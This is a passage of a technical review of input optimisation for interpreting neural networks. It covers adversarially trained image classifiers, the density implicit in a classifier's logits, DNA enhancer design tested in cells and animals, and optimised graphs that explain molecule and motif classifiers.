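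Other experiments show that the result depends on the network as well as the starting image. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) started from photographs and raised the logit of a randomly chosen class, again with a limit of 40. On an ordinary network, the search produced a grainy version of the starting photograph. On an adversarially trained one, the result resembled the target class. The searches were otherwise the same, so the difference must come from the networks.

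Engstrom and colleagues maximised the activation of units in the last hidden layer, starting from photographs or random noise. On the adversarially trained network, a given unit produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that feature. On ordinary networks, the results looked meaningless or abstract. Jitter and rotation improved these results, but they were still much harder to recognise than those from the adversarially trained network.

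In another test, they changed one photograph until its activations in that layer matched those of a second photograph. With an ordinary network, the changed photograph often still looked like the first. With the adversarially trained network, it resembled the second, even when the second belonged to a class absent from training. Training against tiny changes had therefore affected how the network responded to images very unlike its training photographs.

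### Image-quality scores

Santurkar and colleagues scored their class images with the Inception Score and FID, but gave no scores for images from an ordinary network. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier is confident about each image and its labels vary across the set. A lower FID is better.

| Source of the images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
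|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 | 7.4 |

By FID, Santurkar and colleagues' images were much further from photographs than BigGAN's, so their high ImageNet score doesn't mean that they look better. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so tend to make the scoring classifier very confident.

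### Faint patterns spread over many pixels

Adversarial training may produce the clearer images because it stops a network from relying on patterns that are individually faint but useful in large numbers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a simple case with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature equals y 95 percent of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d other features is random, with mean ηy and variance 1.

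With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9 percent of the time. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 reverses the mean and reduces the accuracy to 0.1 percent. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely on the average, while one trained adversarially will rely on the strong feature.

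Input optimisation would slightly raise 10,000 features for the first classifier, much like adding speckle to an image, but would raise one conspicuous feature for the second.

Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible structures, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. When they trained linear classifiers to distinguish fives from sevens, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, but adversarial training did not.

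*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) analyses two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width and vanishingly small input changes, where adversarial training penalises the size of the input gradient. If the adversary can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the penalty is on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which tends to set small entries to zero. This explanation fits the Santurkar images less well, because the networks behind them were trained with a limit on the total length of the change. The penalty is then on the gradient's ordinary length, which shrinks small entries but has no special tendency to set them to zero.

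A classifier that no longer relies on faint patterns can still rely on spurious ones. Santurkar and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from zebras despite adversarial changes, which were limited in size at each pixel, and it apparently associated "horse" with blue sky. The sky is large, so such small changes can't hide it. The images generated from the network revealed this association, much as the arm in the dumbbell images revealed a similar problem.

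### The density implicit in a classifier's logits

Another explanation treats the classifier as a model of the images themselves. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use the logits s_y(x) to define a joint probability density for an image x and a class y:

p(x, y) = exp(s_y(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability one. Summing over the classes gives a density for the image alone:

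log p(x) = log Σ_y exp(s_y(x)) − log Z

The first term on the right is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax, so this interpretation does not change the classifier's predictions.

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the log-sum-exp is 2.41. Adding 3 to all three raises it to 5.41, which makes the image's probability density about 20 times (e³) as high, but the class probabilities stay at 67, 24 and 9 percent. Ordinary training optimises only the class probabilities, so it doesn't directly constrain the density.

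Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) concluded in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a class image made by raising a raw logit could show a pattern that has no influence on the network's decisions. This is possible because adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves all the predictions unchanged but adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient.

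The log-softmax doesn't have this problem, because g cancels, but its gradient isn't fully reliable either. Adding a ripple such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

If predictions constrain gradients so little, it is surprising that class images are ever recognisable. Srinivas and Fleuret proposed that they are recognisable when the classifier's implicit density happens to match that of the data. On this view, optimising an input to raise a class's logit finds a peak of the density for that class.

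To test this, they trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which fits the gradients of the implicit log-density to those of the data. Another reversed this objective to make the fit worse, and a third penalised the length of the logit's gradient. They then made class images by gradient ascent and had a separate classifier label them. The table gives the results as percentages.

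| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Class images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The reversed version is good evidence that fitting the density matters, since it was more accurate than the score-matched one but gave much worse images. However, the gradient penalty gave the best images without explicitly fitting the density, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. None of the images looked realistic. For small changes to the input, adversarial training has nearly the same effect as a gradient penalty, because the worst change of length ε raises the loss by about ε times the length of the loss gradient.

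Grathwohl and colleagues trained the density directly. They generated images by noisy gradient ascent on the log-sum-exp, then adjusted the weights to lower the log-sum-exp for those images and raise it for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier was 92.9 percent accurate, compared with 93.6 percent for the same design with ordinary training. Training was unstable, and they regularly had to restart it.

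Starting from noise, they then searched for images that each network classified as "car" with more than 90 percent confidence. The ordinary network's images were unstructured noise, and an adversarially trained network's images had some structure but were unrealistic. Only the jointly trained network's images had visible features of cars. This suggests that Santurkar and colleagues' class images look realistic partly because they started from blended photographs.

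### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the clearer gradients by the direction in which a network is robust. Noise added to a photograph has one component along the data manifold and another perpendicular to it. A network is robust off the manifold if its output changes little in response to the perpendicular component. Srinivas et al. prove that, for very small noise, the share of the response that comes from off-manifold noise equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold.

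In the linear classifier example, the data lie along the direction (2, 1). The gradient (3, −4) has a squared length of 25, of which only 0.8 lies in that direction, so 97 percent lies off the manifold. For the gradient (0.8, 0.4), none of the squared length lies off the manifold.

Robust training may shrink mainly the off-manifold part of the gradient because the network can lose that part without classifying the training photographs any worse, whereas it needs some gradient along the manifold to distinguish the classes. The difference would then come from the classification loss, since the penalty on the gradient treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this explanation but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

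Their experiments support it. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing pressure towards robustness and estimated the manifold near each photograph with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Ordinary networks responded more to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. Increasing the pressure first reduced the response to off-manifold noise. Increasing it further also reduced the response to noise along the manifold, and accuracy dropped steeply.

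One study compared the classifiers' gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the gradient of the log-density. The two looked most alike at an intermediate level of robustness, when the classifiers were still accurate. More robustness therefore doesn't always make the gradients clearer.

The pattern was the same for a gradient penalty, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. Kaur and colleagues had already made recognisable class images with smoothed networks, so adversarial training isn't essential for this. Their images often lacked overall coherence, such as one for "solar dish" that contained several overlapping dishes. Smoothing with more noise tended to produce one object, while less noise scattered parts of objects around the image. The scattered pieces of bell pepper in earlier class images may therefore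 be partly due to the network's sensitivity to fine detail. But averaging over noise also resembles jitter, so some of the improvement could come from a smoother search.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and the networks became more resistant to adversarial changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the region of inputs a network assigns to a concept has fewer dimensions in more robust networks, which gives input optimisation fewer ways to leave the manifold.

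A gradient along the manifold could still highlight the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the class, from the distractor, the part that doesn't. They proved that the gradient of the best possible classifier contains only signal. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit and a letter "A" that was unrelated to the label. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was larger than in an ordinary network.

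But this separation may not exist in a dataset with many varied classes, because backgrounds often carry information about the class. Even the best classifier's gradient could then include the grass around a sheep.

### A different and less accurate network

An image optimised for an adversarially trained network explains that network, but not necessarily the ordinary network that someone might otherwise use. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier's optimised input would show the one strong feature, while the ordinary classifier relies almost entirely on the other 10,000 features.

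Real networks differ too. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that ResNet-50s classified correctly before and after adversarial changes of length up to 3, as reported by Engstrom and colleagues.

| Dataset and training | Unmodified | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 57.9 | 35.2 |
| Nine broad classes, ordinary | 98.0 | 4.7 |
| Nine broad classes, adversarial | 92.4 | 81.9 |

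The ordinary network must have been right, and the one trained to resist adversarial changes wrong, on at least 18 percent of the ImageNet photographs. The network Santurkar and colleagues used for their ImageNet images was only 45 percent accurate.

There is some evidence that a robust network's gradients can help to explain an ordinary network. Srinivas and Fleuret used gradients from each of their four networks to choose the least important pixels in a photograph, replaced those pixels with the average colour, and gave the altered photograph to the ordinary network. The ordinary network stayed more accurate with pixels chosen from the gradients of the score-matched or gradient-penalised networks than with pixels chosen from its own. But gradients can do well on this test just by locating the object, so the result doesn't show that the networks use the same features of the object.

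*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that images sampled from the region CLIP matches with "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, as did those for a string of random letters. A recognisable bedroom from a robust model would not show whether the model also matches such images with that class, so a clear picture could leave out a lot.

Some of the accuracy loss may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in their example, any classifier with 99 percent accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19 percent on adversarially changed ones, however much training data it has. Training with a smaller limit on the size of the adversarial changes can reduce the loss. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier trained this way, which keeps high accuracy and can still generate images.

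The resistant networks in *Natural Jammers* and in the study of medical images, both from 2026, were still less accurate on ordinary images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) uses the implicit density to look for a better balance between accuracy, robustness and image generation.

The difference between the two networks doesn't matter when the robust classifier is the one in use and the aim is to produce a convincing picture. For example, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a robust classifier specifically to guide an image generator, partly because an ordinary classifier's gradients can change without affecting its accuracy.

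Clearer class images can also be a privacy risk. In a face-recognition network, each class is a person, so a clear class image may reveal that person's face. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines searches meant to reconstruct such faces. With adversarially trained networks, the gradients showed the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

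## DNA and molecule classifiers

People can usually tell by eye whether an optimised image shows its class, but nobody can tell by looking at a DNA sequence whether a protein binds to it. Biologists have catalogued the patterns that many proteins bind to, so researchers can compare an optimised sequence with those patterns. They can also make the sequence in a laboratory and measure what it does in living cells. Optimised molecules can be checked against known chemistry, which rules out many of the structures that a search can produce.

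### The Deep Motif Dashboard

DNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, written A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by binding to short patterns in the chain, known as motifs. *Deep Motif Dashboard* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016) trained networks to predict whether a particular transcription factor binds to a 101-letter sequence.

The 108 datasets came from one human cell line, each for a different transcription factor. Each had an average of about 31,000 training sequences, and 1,000 test sequences. Half the sequences were real DNA from places where an experiment had detected the protein, and the rest were shuffled copies with the same pairs of neighbouring letters. A network therefore can't succeed by counting letters or pairs, and has to find longer patterns. But it may also learn other differences between real and shuffled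 DNA, such as the motifs of other proteins that bind nearby.

For each protein they trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network (which reads the sequence one position at a time and carries information forward) and a combination of the two. On average, the combined network scored a randomly chosen binding sequence above a randomly chosen shuffled one 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 90.2 percent for the convolutional network and 87.6 percent for the recurrent one.

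The input is a table X with four numbers per position, one for each letter. The number for the letter that is present is 1 and the others are 0, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). This is called one-hot encoding. For the class-level explanation, Lanchantin and colleagues looked for a table with a high value of

S₊(X) − λ‖X‖²

where S₊ is the network's probability that the protein binds. They call this class optimisation. It is Simonyan and colleagues' objective with a probability in place of the logit. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would reward large entries and is presumably a misprint.)

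### Recovering known motifs

JASPAR, a public database of motifs, had entries for 57 of the 108 proteins. Lanchantin and colleagues extracted motifs from the networks in four ways and used a program called Tomtom to test whether each one significantly matched the JASPAR motif for that protein:

- For a saliency map, they took the nine neighbouring letters of a test sequence with the highest total saliency.
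- For filter activation, the older practice, they took the nine letters that most strongly activated a filter in the first layer.
- For the recurrent networks, they fed in longer and longer pieces of a test sequence and took the nine letters where the output moved most towards "binds".
- For class optimisation, they used the optimised sequence itself.

The first three methods start from a test sequence, so they give 500 results per protein, one for each binding sequence in the test set. Class optimisation gives one result per protein. The table shows the number of matches, averaged over the 57 proteins for the first three methods.

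| Method | Out of | Convolutional | Recurrent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 500 sequences | 243.9 (49%) | 138.6 (28%) | 168.1 (34%) |
| Filter activation | 500 sequences | 173.4 (35%) | – | 74.2 (15%) |
| Change in output | 500 sequences | – | 53.5 (11%) | 113.2 (23%) |
| Class optimisation | 57 proteins | 19 (33%) | 11 (19%) | 13 (23%) |

The 49 percent for saliency maps and the 33 percent for class optimisation count different things, so they do not show that saliency maps are better. Combining the saliency maps would probably recover all 57 motifs if the maps matched in about half of the sequences for every protein, but only about 28 if they matched in every sequence for half of the proteins and in none for the rest.

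The saliency maps also have an advantage over class optimisation. Their nine letters come from real DNA centred on the place where the experiment detected the protein, so even a randomly placed window would sometimes contain the motif, though Lanchantin and colleagues don't report how often. Class optimisation has to build the motif from the network alone, so its 19 matches are a better result than the percentage makes them look. Comparing saliency maps with filter activation is fairer, since both choose nine letters from the same sequences. The saliency maps clearly did better in that comparison.

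For the 38 proteins without a match, the search may have stopped at a poor local maximum, or the network may rely on the motif of a partner protein. In the second case, the optimised sequence would correctly explain the network but still fail the test, because JASPAR describes what the protein binds to, not what the network has learned.

The most accurate networks also didn't recover the most motifs. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the combined network uses relations between motifs as well as the motifs themselves. Its saliency maps showed influential letters far from the known motif, and it was the only one of the three networks to correctly classify an NFYB binding sequence that contained no clear JASPAR motif. Their explanation is reasonable, but it may also be harder to optimise an input through recurrent layers. The optimised sequences for both networks with recurrent layers were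 less clear than those for the convolutional network.

### Why a gradient step doesn't give a letter

A gradient search changes its input by small amounts, but DNA has no letters between A and C. One step might turn a letter encoded as (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.3, −0.1, 0), which doesn't encode any letter. Lanchantin and colleagues accepted such numbers because they only wanted a pattern to look at, but making the DNA requires actual letters.

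*Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models* (2017) solved this by giving each position four adjustable scores and turning them into probabilities with the softmax formula. The network then receives the probabilities in place of the ones and zeros. This is called a continuous relaxation. If l_j is the score of letter j, p_j its probability and g_j the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input for that letter, then the gradient with respect to l_j is

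p_j (g_j − Σₖ pₖgₖ)

Take a sequence of just one position, and suppose that the network's output is 0 for A, 1 for C, 3 for G and 0 for T, and changes linearly in between. The search starts with all four scores at zero, so each letter has a probability of 0.25 and the output is 1. The gradients are −0.25 for A, 0 for C, 0.5 for G and −0.25 for T. With a step size of 2, one step gives:

| Letter | Output for this letter | Score after one step | Probability after one step |
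|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| G | 3 | 1 | 0.55 |
| T | 0 | −0.5 | 0.12 |

The output has risen to 1.86. Further steps bring the probability of G close to 1, and at the end we take the most probable letter.

Linder and Seelig (2021), in *Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design*, point out two weaknesses of this method. One is that a search can get stuck. If the score for C had reached 8 while the others were still 0, the probability of G would be 0.0003 and its gradient would be 0.0007, about 750 times smaller than at the start, even though G is the better letter. This can easily happen in a long sequence, where the best letter at one position depends on the letters chosen at the others.

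The other weakness is that the network is trained only on real letters, so its output for a mixture may be meaningless. Suppose the network in the example also adds 8 × (1 − the largest of the four inputs). For a real letter the largest input is 1, so the extra term is zero and training never affects it. For an even mixture the term is 6 and the output rises from 1 to 7, which is higher than the output for any real letter. The search would stay at the even mixture and would not show which letter is best.

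To fix this, Linder and Seelig draw a letter at random according to the probabilities and give the network that letter. Drawing a letter has no gradient, so they use the gradient of the softmax instead, which is called the straight-through estimator. Suppose the draw after the first step is C. The network receives (0, 1, 0, 0) and returns 1, the extra term stays at zero, and the gradient still indicates that G would be better. G's score therefore rises, although the network hasn't yet received a G. The substitute gradient is an approximation, because it describes the effect of adding a little G, while the search will replace the whole letter.

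Sampling alone didn't make the search much faster. The full method, Fast SeqProp, also rescales the scores at each step so that no letter's score can grow unchecked, as C's did. On three of the five networks tested, 200 steps of Fast SeqProp gave results at least as good as 20,000 steps of earlier gradient methods.

The optimised sequences contained recognisable binding sites. The sequence for a network that predicts binding by the protein SPI1 had several copies of the SPI1 motif, and the sequence for a network that predicts CTCF binding had four CTCF sites. The repetition resembles the scattered pieces of bell pepper, although real regulatory DNA often contains several sites too.

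### Sequences that fool the network

A search that uses real letters can still produce sequences unlike natural DNA. One of the five networks, Optimus 5-Prime, predicts how many ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines) attach to a messenger RNA from the sequence at its start. For this network, the search returned sequences made mostly of T. A later version, trained with additional data, correctly predicted that such sequences lower the number of ribosomes.

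Linder and Seelig added a variational autoencoder, a model that estimates how probable a sequence is under the training data, as a prior. The prior penalises a sequence only if it is less probable than typical real ones by more than a set margin. This helped with the T-rich sequences. For enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity, the prior lowered the median score on the network under study from 3.5 to 3.25 and raised the median score on an independent network from 0.43 to 0.55. Most enhancers generated with the prior scored in the middle on the independent network, whereas some generated without it scored very well and others badly. The prior made no difference for a third kind of sequence, because the search without it already stayed close to the data.

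Scores on a second network are much cheaper than experiments, but two networks trained on similar data can share a mistake.

### Laboratory tests

Gosai, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, tested 51,000 optimised sequences in human cells. They wanted DNA that switches on a gene in one type of cell but not in others, which would be useful in gene therapy.

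Their convolutional network, Malinois, predicts how strongly a sequence of 200 letters activates a gene in each of three cell lines, derived from blood, liver and nerve cells. They trained it on measurements for 776,474 sequences. Malinois has no classes, but input optimisation works the same way on a predicted activity as on a logit. The search maximised

activity in the target cells − the higher of the activities in the other two

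which rewards selectivity, like raising the hartebeest logit while lowering the impala one.

They made 36,000 sequences, a third of them with Fast SeqProp and the rest with two methods that test mutations and need no gradient. They made another 15,000 with Fast SeqProp while penalising the motifs that the earlier searches used most. For comparison, they took 12,000 natural sequences that Malinois predicted to be highly specific, and 12,000 that biologists would have picked because of chemical signs of activity in the target cells.

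A sequence counted as specific if it met two conditions. It had to be at least twice as active in the target cells as in the less active of the other two cell types, and its activity in those two had to differ by less than its activity in the target cells and the more active of the two. The stricter test required a gap four times as large on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the percentages that passed.

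| Sequences | Specific | Specific on the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 94.1 | 54.7 |
| Optimised, common motifs penalised | 92.4 | 30.8 |
| Natural, chosen by Malinois | 73.6 | 21.5 |
| Natural, chosen by signs of activity | 40.6 | 4.7 |

The comparison in the last row is slightly unfair. Those natural sequences showed activity at their own place in the genome, but the experiment measured all sequences next to a test gene on a separate piece of DNA. Gosai and colleagues had collected the training data the same way. The comparison with the natural sequences selected using Malinois doesn't have this problem, and the optimised sequences still did clearly better.

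Most of the improvement came from lower activity in the wrong cells. In those cells, the optimised sequences typically had 0.62 times the activity of control sequences, compared with 1.06 and 1.33 times for the two natural groups. The optimised sequences achieved this by combining motifs that activate genes in the target cells with motifs that repress them elsewhere. Among the sequences for blood cells, for example, 89 percent of the optimised ones (without the motif penalty) contained both the activating motif GATA and the repressing motif MEIS2, compared with 18 percent of the natural ones. Someone who looked only at the strongest natural examples could easily have missed how much Malinois favours this combination.

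To find these motifs, Gosai and colleagues applied an attribution method based on integrated gradients to both natural and optimised sequences. Optimisation and attribution complement each other here, because optimisation produced the sequences with the strongest predicted effect and attribution identified which of their 200 letters were responsible.

The team also tested six of the optimised sequences in zebrafish. Two of the three designed for the liver worked, as did two of the three designed for nerve cells. One of the nerve-cell sequences was also active in the cortex of mice. The team had picked the six using the laboratory results, further predictions and their own judgement, so the success rate for a randomly chosen optimised sequence may be lower.

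### Tests in flies, mice and messenger RNA

Earlier designs had succeeded in animals. *Targeted design of synthetic enhancers for selected tissues in the Drosophila embryo* (de Almeida, Schaub and colleagues, 2023) describes enhancers designed for five fruit fly tissues, and *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers* (Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues, 2023) describes enhancers designed for particular cell types.

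In *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo*, Chen, Loubiere and colleagues (2026) designed five enhancers each for the heart, the limbs and the central nervous system. All 15 were active in the intended tissue. Four of the heart enhancers and four of the nervous-system ones were active nowhere else, but all five limb enhancers were also weakly active in related tissue in the face and trunk. The networks were first trained on which parts of the genome are accessible to proteins, and then on only 311 to 432 tested enhancers per tissue.

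Designing for a single region of the brain was harder. Both forebrain enhancers worked, but one was also active in the limbs. The search had penalised activity in other parts of the nervous system but not in the limbs. One of the two midbrain enhancers did nothing, and a copying error in the DNA spoiled the test of the other.

*Optimizing 5’UTRs for mRNA-delivered gene editing using deep learning* (Castillo-Hair, Fedak and colleagues, 2024) used Optimus 5-Prime to improve messenger RNA that carries instructions for a gene-editing enzyme. Of 29 sequences designed to attract as many ribosomes as possible, 24 gave a high rate of editing. Some of the others attracted many ribosomes but gave little editing. Their RNA broke down sooner, and a large share of the molecules had no ribosomes. The search had found good inputs for the quantity it was maximising, but that quantity was an imperfect guide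 to editing.

More recent computational work uses more than a single network's score. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) trained a DNA generator on about 700,000 sequences from Gosai and colleagues' data. Predicted activity was higher without a penalty for moving away from the original generator, and the paper attributes this to over-optimisation. SafeEdit-CRE (Xia, Wang and Xia, 2026) changes at most 20 letters of a natural sequence, guided by Malinois and a group of differently built networks, then evaluates the result with a separate group not used in the search.

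### What a working sequence shows about the network

Malinois predicted that the optimised sequences would be specific, and 94 percent of them were when tested in cells, although they resemble nothing in the human genome. Its predictions for these sequences correlated with the measurements at between 0.79 and 0.91, close to the 0.88 to 0.89 for natural sequences it hadn't seen in training. So the network had learned something that holds well outside the natural data, and the sequences that worked are not the DNA equivalent of fooling images.

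One reason may be that letters leave less room for fooling inputs. An image search can raise a logit by changing 150,528 values very slightly, but the smallest change a search that uses real letters can make is to replace one of 200 letters. The T-rich sequences show that fooling inputs can still occur.

We can learn much less from laboratory success about what the network responds to. Suppose that motifs X and Y always occur together in natural DNA, that the network responds only to X, and that cells respond only to Y. A search without a prior would return a sequence containing X but not Y, and its failure in cells would expose the network's mistake. But if the search used a model of natural DNA as a prior, the prior might add Y. The sequence would then work, and we could wrongly conclude that the network had learned the right motif.

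An explanation can be accurate even if the sequence fails in the laboratory. The T-rich sequences were bad at attracting ribosomes, but the first version of Optimus 5-Prime did give them high scores, so they were accurate explanations of that network. We can test in the laboratory whether the network is right about a sequence, but to find out why the network gives it a high score, we have to change the sequence and see how the output changes.

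Gosai and colleagues used both an attribution method and a mutation experiment to study the sequence that worked in mice. The attribution method highlighted binding sites for two families of proteins, ETS and CREB. The researchers also made every possible single-letter change to the sequence and measured the activity of each version in nerve-derived cells. Changes at the highlighted letters had the largest effects. For this sequence, at least, the network and the cells seem to depend on the same letters. The same comparison would be worth making for sequences that failed, where the network and the cells should differ.

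### Building a molecule one bond at a time

Chemists often represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In a graph neural network, every node has a list of numbers, and each layer updates a node's list using the lists of its neighbours. After a few layers, the network usually averages all the nodes' lists and computes the logits from the average.

Optimising a molecular graph raises the same problem as optimising DNA, because a bond is either there or not. It also raises a new one, because most ways of connecting atoms are not possible molecules, whereas any string of letters is a possible piece of DNA.

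Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, avoided gradients on the graph by training a second network to build it. The builder starts from a single atom, such as carbon. At each step it adds one bond, either between two atoms already in the graph or from one of them to a new atom. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out steps and repeats the kinds that earn a high reward. The reward for a step has three parts:

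R = (p − 1/k) + λ₁ × average of (p′ − 1/k) + λ₂ × rule penalty

Here k is the number of classes and p is the target class's probability for the graph so far. The builder also completes the graph ten times at random, and p′ is that class's probability for each finished graph. With two classes, a p of 0.8, an average p′ of 0.9 and λ₁ = 1, a step that breaks no rule has a reward of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If the reward is negative, the program undoes the step.

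Yuan and colleagues first tried this on a network that distinguishes graphs with cycles from graphs without. The graphs built for the "cyclic" class always contained cycles, and those built for the "acyclic" class never did.

They then used MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. The graphs for "mutagenic" often contained rings of carbon atoms and NO₂ groups (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms), both of which chemists associate with mutations. Many of the graphs for "non-mutagenic" contained chlorine. But when the builder started from a chlorine atom with "mutagenic" as the target, it also found graphs with a high probability for that class, so chlorine alone doesn't determine the predicted class.

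### GNNInterpreter

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, returned to gradients by using a relaxation. Each possible bond has an adjustable score ω, and the search draws its strength from

a = sigmoid((ω + log ε − log(1 − ε)) / τ)

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into that same range. The temperature τ controls how close the result is to all or nothing. If ω is 0, so that the bond is as likely as not, and ε happens to be 0.7, then τ = 1 gives a strength of 0.7, while the τ = 0.2 that Wang and Shen used gives 0.986. The bond is almost fully present, but its strength still has a gradient. Atom types work similarly, with the Gumbel-softmax that DEXTER uses for words.

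The search maximises

S_c(G) + μ × cos(e(G), ē_c)

where S_c is the class logit and e(G) is the list of numbers from which the network computes its logits. The average of this list over the class's training graphs is ē_c. The cosine is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. Further penalties limit the number of bonds and encourage the graph to hang together.

The published graph for "mutagenic" contained five NO₂ groups, while the one for "non-mutagenic" contained no oxygen. The network gave each graph a probability of 1 for its intended class.

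Wang and Shen checked this by attaching between zero and five NO₂ groups to 1,000 small random graphs. When they attached fewer than five, they added random groups of three atoms so the total number of atoms stayed the same.

| NO₂ groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "mutagenic" (%) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 24.1 | 60.0 | 92.9 |

The groups clearly raise the probability. However, this network averages over all the atoms, so it may respond to the share of atoms in NO₂ groups rather than the number of groups. The experiment can't separate the two because it keeps the total number of atoms fixed. The graphs are also unlike real molecules. Five groups contain 15 atoms, and an average MUTAG molecule has only 18. The network still classifies 95 percent of the real test molecules correctly, so it probably uses other evidence, such as what the NO₂ group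 is attached to.

The graph for "non-mutagenic" has no distinctive pattern because, as the first column of the table shows, the network predicts this class by default, unless the input contains enough evidence for the other class. It classifies almost any graph without NO₂ groups as non-mutagenic, so the optimised graph for a default class like this is largely arbitrary.

When Wang and Shen removed the cosine term, the search found graphs with a much higher logit for "mutagenic" and no NO₂ groups. They regard these graphs as uninformative because they lie outside the real data. But the cosine term pulls the search towards the average mutagenic molecule, which could introduce NO₂ groups whether or not the logit depends on them. VITAL's use of real photographs raised the same doubt. The counting experiment resolves it here because it doesn't use the cosine term. The graphs without NO₂ are still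 informative about the network, since they show that it can classify a graph as mutagenic based on quite different features.

### A wrong rule in an accurate network

The paper's most convincing result comes from artificial data. Wang and Shen built graphs with coloured nodes and hid one of four small motifs in most of them. A network learned to identify the motif, or to output "others" if there was none, with 99.6 percent accuracy.

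For two of the motifs, "House-X" and "Complete-4", the optimised graph didn't match the real motif, although the network gave the optimised graph a probability of 1. Wang and Shen compared the two graphs to guess which rule the network was using. For House-X, they guessed that nodes of some colours need three neighbours and nodes of other colours need four. They then drew eight false motifs that satisfy this rule and attached each one to 5,000 graphs. Depending on the false motif, the network classified between 55 and 88 percent of these graphs as House-X, compared with 99.8 percent for the real motif.

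For Complete-4, six of seven false motifs caused misclassification about 60 percent of the time. The seventh did so in only 2 of 5,000 graphs, so the guessed rule is incomplete. Testing false motifs that break the rule would also have been useful. The training data provide a similar test, since the "others" graphs contained motifs with one edge missing, and the network hardly ever confused those with real motifs.

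The false motifs didn't occur in the test set, so test accuracy couldn't have revealed the fault, and attributions on test graphs would have been unlikely to. The search produced a hypothesis that people could check by making new examples.

### Impossible molecules

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs for MUTAG may not be real compounds. Their only chemical rule limits the number of an atom's neighbours to its valency, the number of bonds it can form, which is four for carbon. They ignored the difference between single and double bonds, so the rule allows a carbon atom with four neighbours, one of them joined by a double bond. Such an atom can't exist because it would need five bonds.

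Wang and Shen object that someone has to write such rules by hand for every new kind of data, and that for some data this is impossible. Their cosine term needs no rules, but it doesn't guarantee a possible molecule either, because it only compares the network's internal numbers, which can be similar for very different graphs, especially after averaging over all the atoms. *GIN-Graph* (2025) trains a graph generator against a discriminator, as in a GAN, and accepts only graphs that pass preset rules.

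Wang and Shen also could not get XGNN to produce a graph of more than two nodes on their own network for graphs with and without cycles, despite a lot of tuning. This suggests that XGNN is sensitive to its settings or to the network under study. It isn't a strict failure to reproduce the original result, because their network had a different design. They could not load the original network because its definition wasn't public.

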